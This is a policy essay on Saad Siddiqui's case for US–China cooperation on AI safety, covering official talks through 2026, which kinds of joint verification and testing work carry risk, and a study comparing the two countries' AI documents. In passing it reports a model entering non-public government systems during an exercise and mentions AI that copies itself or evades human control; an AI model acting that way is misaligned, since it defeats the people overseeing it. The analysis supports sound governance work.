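# Saad Siddiqui's case for US–China cooperation on AI safety

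## Who Saad Siddiqui is and the rivalry he writes about

Saad Siddiqui is an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher who studies relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. He and his co-authors expect the two countries to keep competing over the technology, but argue that cooperation is possible and worthwhile on a limited set of the risks that cross borders. They focus on AI safety, the research and rules that aim to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control.

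Siddiqui came to AI safety from studying politics and China. The fullest account of his career is *Saad Siddiqui*, a profile by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the University of Oxford research group where he is an affiliate. He has a bachelor's degree in politics and anthropology from Cambridge and a master's in global affairs from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and he completed an intensive Mandarin programme. He worked in Singapore as a management consultant at Bain, where his clients included makers of advanced semiconductors, the goods the US and Chinese governments now argue about most. A fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then in Oxford, gave him time to work on Sino-Western cooperation on AI safety.

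From there he went to the Safe AI Forum (SAIF). MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a senior researcher there on its page *Saad Siddiqui*. SAIF began as a project financially sponsored by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to FAR.AI's *Saad Siddiqui*. His job at SAIF is to support the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western AI scientists.

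That job gives him a professional stake in concluding that dialogue is worthwhile, because SAIF exists to promote international cooperation on extreme AI risks and would have little to do if such cooperation were hopeless. His stake is a reason to look closely at the parts of his case that rest on judgement, such as how similar two countries' documents must be to count as agreeing, but it doesn't refute the case.

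Siddiqui sets out his views mainly in three sources. The first, a co-authored paper from April 2025, is about the areas of technical AI safety in which geopolitical rivals could work together. The second, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025), compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries and finds at least partial agreement on most of the risks it tracks. The third, an interview published in March 2026, is the only one in which he speaks for himself alone. The document study has eight authors. Siddiqui and Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford were its core contributors, and the others included researchers at GovAI, Stanford, Harvard and George Washington University, so SAIF was far from the only organization with an interest in the result.

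SCAI's *Saad SIDDIQUI* (2025) lists him as a contributor to the Singapore Conference on AI that April. SAIF publishes a fortnightly newsletter on Chinese AI development and regulation. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* states that the newsletter's posts give their individual authors' views and not SAIF's positions, so they may not reflect Siddiqui's views either.

### Three tracks

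Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In a Track 1 dialogue, governments talk officially, as American and Chinese delegations did about AI in Geneva in May 2024. In a Track 2 dialogue, the participants are scholars, scientists, former officials or companies, and they can't commit a government to anything. IDAIS is the Track 2 dialogue closest to Siddiqui's work.

Track 1.5 lies between the two. Serving officials attend alongside the outsiders, but in a private capacity. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran a dialogue on nuclear strategy in this form with Chinese partners for years. Officers and diplomats could try out an idea there without committing their governments to it.

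The boundaries between tracks are blurry in practice. Siddiqui and colleagues define Track 2 as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors, but they include Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversations with Xi Jinping about AI risk. Kissinger fits that definition because he had been out of office for decades, but Xi, as China's president, does not.

### Chips and the "AI race"

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. US export controls restrict the sale of these chips, and of the tools for making them, to China. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, semiconductor controls began under Donald Trump in 2020, and Joe Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Trump's second administration then signalled that it would simplify the rules but not abolish them.

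The controls act more as a shifting limit on which chips China can buy than as a complete ban. In November 2026 the limit was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip that Chinese buyers could purchase under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That same week the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also targeting overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, which had been an obvious way around the limits on buying chips.

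The controls reflect a way of talking about AI as a race. If leadership in AI decides which country is stronger and richer, anything that slows a developer down, including safety testing, seems to help the other side. Vice President JD Vance said bluntly, in a line that Siddiqui and colleagues quote, that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

Trump drew the same inference in May 2026, after a visit to Beijing. Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces his exchange with Fox News. Asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, meaning limits on what AI systems may do or how companies release them, he replied that this was hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", but added that he wanted some anyway. In an interview reproduced in the same post, Bessent said the two countries should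 agree on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. That reason for guardrails applies whichever country is ahead, because a terrorist group with such a model would be a problem for both governments.

So the same administration, and even the same interview, can combine the race framing with a willingness to talk. Siddiqui and his colleagues make a similar point over a longer period. They finished their analysis before Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American documents, and had to consider how many of their findings would still hold. They concluded that the tone had changed most, since the new administration avoided the word "safety". They wrote that chip controls had persisted across the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations, as had American engagement in technical standards bodies and "a limited but important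 willingness" to negotiate with Beijing. They expected all three to last.

The forecast has held up well so far, though largely because it includes the word "limited". The willingness to talk went almost unused for two years, as the record below shows.

### Official contact, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The declaration acknowledged risks ranging from unfairness and loss of privacy to catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, China did not join the intergovernmental statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' separate pledges. That year China also co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI in the United Nations General Assembly.

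The US and China held their first government talks solely on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which ended without a joint statement or a project. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

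After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government was lukewarm about reviving the AI talks and dealt with China mainly over chips, according to Geopolitechs. That changed when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement at that point, and Trump and Bessent confirmed the idea only loosely, in the television interviews mentioned above.

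The first session took place on 20 September 2026, about 28 months after Geneva, during trade talks in New York led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Shortly beforehand, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI systems. *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which is consistent with the earlier meeting in Geneva.

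In 2024 the White House's National Security Council, the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry ran the AI talks. In 2026 economic officials discussed AI alongside tariffs. The change helps because these officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, but it probably also makes the AI talks more vulnerable when a trade truce weakens.

Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a standing AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted from the International Business Times, quotes both governments' accounts of the deal, which differ slightly. The White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's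 State Council called it the AI Dialogue and said the next exchange would occur "in November 2026".

Expectations for that round differed too. In early October 玉渊谭天, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), based on what people close to the negotiations had told it. It said the two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents to report, how fast, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice.

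Bessent gave a more practical list in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost of a Straits Times report. Only incident alerts are plainly on both lists.

Even there the details are missing. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the country that receives an alert should do. The article also reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. Nothing the two governments have published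 establishes whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" and that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks, but does not mention a separate AI session or the incident channel. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

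By 5 December no public account of a separate session had emerged. The governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Under the American wording, "by November", Rubio's technical conversations might also count.

The Shenzhen summit produced some agreement on AI, though the accounts of it are mostly American. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. By the end of the interview, he was describing a much narrower rule, that no "major military operation"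 should start without a human.

On either reading, the understanding covers more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. Xinhua's readout quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control in general and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The new chip restrictions had come out three days before the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

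## Why rivals might cooperate on safety, and which work is safe to share

Once rivals agree to talk about AI safety, they have to decide which work they can safely do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) address this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, using the United States and China as their main example. The paper has 22 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Siddiqui and Ben Bucknall, an Oxford researcher, contributed equally to it.

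Siddiqui and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals separately. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions but took on no joint work. In collaboration, the parties do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model. Most of the dangers the paper lists come from collaboration, because two countries that only agree on a goal don't have to let each other into their laboratories.

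The authors don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rivals sometimes cooperate on strategic technologies because each of them gains from it, even while they compete.
2. Many of the same reasons apply to AI, whose harms can cross borders.
3. Cooperation on AI safety also carries risks for the countries that take part, and the size of those risks depends on the kind of technical work.
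4. In two kinds of work, research on verification and the writing of shared protocols, partners can keep the risks fairly small.
5. Those two areas may therefore suit rivals better than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

This conclusion is only about risk. Bucknall and colleagues state that they did not investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area. The claim that the US and China *should* work together on verification also requires the premise that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks.

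### Precedents

The first reason for rivals to cooperate is that no country can control some risks alone. For example, criminals launder money across borders through cryptocurrency, so the US and China agreed in 2024 to fight it together. Bucknall and colleagues also include the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons in this category, since that danger shrinks only if both sides show restraint.

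A country that leads in a technology may also share some of it with a rival. In the early 1960s the US shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. A country leading in AI would likewise share a safety technique only if its rival's use of it made both countries safer and sharing it exposed no commercial or military secrets. The authors' example is a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval.

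Rivals may also want to know more about each other so that neither panics. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, with sensors of an agreed type and resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. The treaty is a useful model for AI because it limited in advance what the observers could learn. It is less encouraging as evidence that such cooperation would last, since the US left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

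The last reason to cooperate is to share costs. American and Russian space agencies share the International Space Station, and rival powers are jointly paying for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years late and that private companies may overtake it. Cost is probably the weakest of the four reasons, because neither the US nor China needs the other's money for most safety research.

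These cases are good evidence that rivals sometimes cooperate, but weaker evidence about the United States and China, because the best-known ones involve the Soviet Union or Russia. China never joined the Open Skies Treaty and is not a partner in the International Space Station.

Outside government, though, Americans and Chinese already work together extensively. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors have been Chinese, although most of the American work has no foreign co-author. In industry, a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced deep learning worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. A sceptic could fairly cite the laboratory as an example of joint research strengthening a competitor.

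### Four risks in four areas

That worry is one of four risks that Bucknall and colleagues consider. The broadest is that safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer, which can make it both safer and more useful. A country in the lead also worries that its rival will gain more.

Some safety work also involves state secrets. For example, researchers can't estimate how much damage AI-directed hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure without knowing where that infrastructure is weak. A hostile partner could also plant a backdoor (a hidden way to get into or manipulate a system) in something the two sides build together, or misuse computers lent for research.

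The authors apply these risks to four kinds of work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems and their hardware. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure means shared tools and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They grade the risks like this:

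| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Gains for the rival in particular | Exposure of sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

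The authors give a reason for each grade but no scale or scoring method, and the differences between grades are small. Evaluations are graded half a step worse than verification on three of the four risks and no worse on the other. I would put little weight on the exact grades. The reasons behind them are easier to judge in particular cases.

Suppose that the US and China want to check how much computing power each has used in a training run.

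- **More capable AI everywhere:** Counting computation doesn't teach anyone to build a better model.
- **Gains for the rival:** The two sides can agree beforehand on the one quantity to measure, much as Open Skies fixed the resolution of the cameras.
- **Sensitive information:** This is harder to contain. An inspector in a data centre may learn what hardware it holds, where that hardware is vulnerable and how the building's security works. Measuring devices that work with any type of chip would reduce the problem.
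- **Opening for harm:** A country that helped to design the checking system could hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Now suppose that they want to test whether a model could help someone to make a biological weapon.

- **More capable AI everywhere:** A test measures ability and doesn't add to it, though developers sometimes treat a difficult test as a target.
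- **Gains for the rival:** Testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and those techniques can be valuable in themselves. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. A good test would also show a would-be weapon maker whether a model was getting closer to what they wanted.
- **Sensitive information:** The questions and the marking scheme may contain specialist knowledge about weapons.
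- **Opening for harm:** Sharing a set of questions gives a partner few openings, but a joint test may require access to the model and the systems around it.

Verification is relatively safe to share because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Protocols are safer still, since writing them mostly means recording existing knowledge and doesn't involve working on an AI system. Their risks are political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies and officials have promoted international telecoms standards that favour Chinese firms, though they consider such misuse the exception. One protocol they proposed in 2025 would set a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report to whom. The two governments' incident channel still had no such protocol in November 2026.

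Experts who weigh benefits as well as obstacles may rank the work differently. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a GovAI fellow, published a small poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September 2026 summit. Seven former US officials with experience of talks with China and six people from unofficial AI safety dialogues scored twelve topics for feasibility and value. AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats had one of the best combined scores.

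Kimmel questioned thirteen people found through his own contacts and referrals, so their answers can't settle the order. But they suggest that the riskiest work to share may also be the most valuable. Governments can reduce this conflict by starting with low-cost information sharing, as Kimmel wants. Officials can discuss how terrorists might misuse a model without exchanging test questions.

### How risky is verification?

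Siddiqui himself calls the risks of cooperating on verification "relatively low" and the potential gains in managing catastrophic risks "significant" in *Interview with Saad Siddiqui*, which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published in March 2026.

The first claim fits the joint paper if "relatively" means compared with infrastructure and evaluations, though the brief interview leaves out the paper's warnings about inspectors and backdoors. The second claim goes beyond the paper, which left the question of benefits to future research. Siddiqui's reason is that the US and China trust each other so little that any agreement on advanced AI would depend on reliable checks. That is plausible, but it shows only that an agreement would need verification, not that one is likely.

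The history of nuclear inspections gives more cause for concern. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the US wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

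Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects a similar trap for AI. A country that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which renews the fear of spying. AI can make this worse, because better analysis lets inspectors catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same records. Even bare reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley wants systems that let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors collected and kept, but considers them unproven against a hostile state.

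Ben Harack, one of Siddiqui's co-authors on the 2025 paper, is more hopeful. In *AI Verification* (2026), he argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Separating research on these tools from their use makes the two views easier to reconcile. Scientists can develop and attack a measuring device on a rack of chips that holds nothing secret. That research could be low-risk, as Siddiqui says, even if inspecting working data centres later proves much more dangerous.

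### Verification research in 2026

Much of the technology is unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. The most feasible mostly help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The ones a treaty would need most are still in research and development: meters on chips that count computation, proofs that a training run took place as declared, and hardware off-switches.

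Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme with single-purpose checking devices in data centres and a separate facility, verified by both sides, that could analyse confidential records without revealing them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips, even when the two sides have no processor they both trust. The record provides evidence of what a declared cluster did, but it doesn't help find clusters that a country has hidden.

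Finding hidden clusters requires tracking the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using checks on exported chips as a trial for later international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also covers chip tracking and inspections, but leaves open whether a country could break an agreement by using consumer chips, which would be far harder to track.

Some engineers have begun piloting verification systems. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that records network traffic and repeats computations to check them. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other mechanisms on H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's checks and publishes the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the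 field, so the published failures of Lucid's mechanisms may be more informative than either company's descriptions.

Political demand has grown as well. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) likewise argues from nuclear history that experts should do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

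This view has some Chinese support. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that cooperation should come before trust, and calls for continuous, independent and jointly designed checks. Dong Ting is a scholar at Tsinghua University, so the article is not a government commitment. Dong also acknowledges that verifiable safety is at an early stage.

Siddiqui returned to the subject in November 2026 with Chinese and Western co-authors in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. He and his co-authors are more guarded than he was in the interview. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

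### Parity, pressure and parallel action

Better tools won't help if one side refuses to accept any limits. Kimmel warns that China may see proposals for an AI deal as a covert way to contain it. He writes that Beijing appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and he thinks this is a better guide to AI than the arms control treaties that optimists cite. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib similarly predict that China will reject any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

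The country ahead in AI may be reluctant too. Daley points out that if its lead could become lasting and decisive, it would have little reason to accept monitoring that warned its rival.

The parity objection is serious for any cap on AI development. It is much weaker against protocols, because a country that is behind does not fall further behind by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. The objection partly applies to verification research. China could join the research without accepting a limit, but some of the benefit would come from agreements that it might refuse until it had caught up. Advance notice of large training runs, which Daley examines, would be a smaller concession for China than a cap, though it would still require monitoring.

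A second dispute is about what talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks that an effective agreement would have to constrain China's AI development and that Beijing won't accept one while it believes it can catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he therefore recommends a narrow safety dialogue combined with much tighter chip controls, to widen an American lead that he put at eight months in May 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) criticise him for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Their criticism is slightly unfair, since McGuire advised Trump to create the conditions for a later agreement, not to seek one yet.

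In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, without bargaining or concessions, and the two exchange warnings and some testing methods. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can come close to building it, and would favour techniques that add far more safety than capability. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talking, but warns that dialogue can drift into binding constraints that disadvantage whichever side honours them.

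Siddiqui's argument requires less than McGuire wants and, for verification, somewhat more than Sheehan's approach does. Shared protocols fit Sheehan's approach well because that approach closely resembles what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. Verification could also help in a limited way by giving each side better evidence that the other runs the safety tests it describes. But the larger gains Siddiqui expects depend on the two countries eventually making commitments that bind both of them and are worth checking. His argument doesn't require the American lead to grow first.

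McGuire's objection that any agreement would be "impossible to verify" is the more direct challenge. But his own plan depends on detecting violations, since he expects a weaker China to comply for fear that superior American AI models would catch it cheating. If he means only that verification is impossible with today's tools, that is a reason to do verification research.

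## Whether China shares American concerns about AI risk

Verification can show whether a country is keeping a promise, but governments only make promises about dangers that worry them. To find out which dangers worry both the US and China, Siddiqui and colleagues compared rules, standards and company papers from the two countries. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes its priorities at home.

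### What the document study found

The researchers gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and finished their analysis that June. They read each document line by line in its original language and picked out 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They labelled each passage with the risks and governance approaches it covered, using an adapted version of AGORA, a Georgetown University scheme for classifying AI policies. They added two categories, one for dangerous capabilities and one for the use of AI itself to improve safety.

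Two authors then graded the overlap on each topic independently and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Overlap | Criterion | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material shows the same understanding | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI for safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Some shared understanding, but key differences | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing or registration |
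| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Almost any two governments would agree on the topics that received strong grades. One example is reliability, which means that a system does what it should without failing.

The moderate grades are more informative. Both countries had a form of registration for AI, but Biden's executive order made developers report powerful models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), while Chinese rules made companies file algorithms that could mobilise the public. On auditing, American companies had promised independent testing, whereas Alibaba described outside testers as an option for firms that couldn't do the testing themselves.

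The paper does not explain the weak grades, because it discusses only promising topics for dialogue. This omission is unfortunate because two of those grades bear directly on current disputes. One is for controls on inputs, which include restrictions on selling chips. The other is for disclosure, which covers what developers must tell others about their systems. A government can't warn another about an AI incident that its own companies have kept secret.

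The sample also makes the comparison lopsided. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. Almost half of the Chinese passages came from companies, and only about a third from the state or the Communist Party. So the study often compares White House orders with documents published by Tencent or Alibaba. The study includes companies because they help shape national rules and show how those rules work in practice. But a Tencent report that mentions American safety tests is weak evidence that the Chinese government wants similar ones.

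The researchers found some of their Chinese documents through a 2023 report on AI safety by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that promotes the subject. Documents chosen this way can show how Chinese institutions think about safety when they address it, but not how much they value it relative to economic growth.

Siddiqui and his co-authors acknowledge several other limits. They did not formally measure agreement between coders, so a reader can't tell how often two people would have labelled the same passage differently. Documents may not show how officials apply a rule. Their American evidence relies heavily on the rescinded Biden order, and continued chip controls don't replace that order's detailed concerns about weapons and model testing. They also say that common ground does not necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable.

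### The hard case: dangerous capabilities

The grade for dangerous capabilities matters most to Siddiqui's argument because these are the capabilities that could cause disasters across borders. This grade combines several dangers, and the gap between the two countries was larger on some than on others.

The authors found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though their evidence is mixed. In 2024, an updated safety standard from TC260, China's main AI standards committee, mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but TC260 removed the reference in a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

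That classification affects what a test can find. A content test checks whether a chatbot refuses to produce forbidden text. Under the Biden order, the question was how much more an attacker could do with an AI system than with the internet alone. A model might pass a content test by refusing every request for a recipe and still help a determined person fix a failed experiment.

Both sides worried that AI could write malicious software or carry out cyberattacks, but Washington also worried about strengthening rival countries, including China. Concern about AI-driven persuasion was widespread in the US and limited in China, despite Beijing's long-standing interest in algorithms that sway opinion. The authors found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but wrote that this was "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

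By the study's own criteria, weapons and hacking fit a "moderate" rating, but persuasion and loss of control look "weak", because a difference in emphasis is enough for a "weak" rating. "Moderate" was therefore a generous summary of the overall position in early 2024.

Chinese institutions have since moved closer to American concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing worry in a new Chinese standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT has added the risks of the most advanced models to its safety benchmark and that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

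These risks still rank fairly low in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts the possibility of losing control of very advanced AI, but gives it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. The same issue notes that China's official white paper on arms control warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not mention other ways AI could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The word "moderate" fits the two countries better now than when it was chosen.

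### Are the official words cheap?

A sceptic can accept every grade in the study and still expect China to do little about the risks its officials mention. Siddiqui does not appear to have published a direct rebuttal to this argument. He and his co-authors concede part of the sceptics' case in the study, and most of the replies to sceptics have come from other people.

McGuire makes the strongest argument about motives. He accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, but thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States. In his account, American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened their leaders in 1962. They then signed two agreements within nine months of the crisis. Chinese leaders have never had such a fright, and he considers their record of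 keeping arms control commitments poor.

Chinese companies' record on AI safety commitments gives some reason to doubt that China shares American concerns. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest report that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul safety pledges had fulfilled them by October 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies signed similar domestic commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing when the industry renewed them the following July. The three writers aren't hostile to Siddiqui's project; the document study thanks all of them for comments.

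They give a mixed account of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Yet in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It is a network of existing institutions that mostly speaks to foreigners, so it can represent China in discussions of AI safety but has little capacity to act.

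Senior Chinese leaders have spoken publicly about AI risk. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American AI safety group MIRI, collects official remarks since 2017. It includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, calls this his first known mention of that risk in relation to AI. She doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

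Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in the same forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged. They began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. McGuire wants to widen the American lead to make Beijing negotiate, but if Lu is right, a wider lead might also make the risks seem remote again.

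Both could be partly right, since China could want to talk both because it fears American power and because it fears its own models. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the leadership has put AI safety on the agenda but hasn't "made up their mind on what they think of it". The record fits that description better than it fits the view that China's leaders are firmly concerned or the view that they are only pretending to be.

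### Safety as political control

Even sincere concern would help little if Chinese officials meant something else by "safety", as Alex Colville argues in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). His main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, update them monthly and guard against 31 risks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

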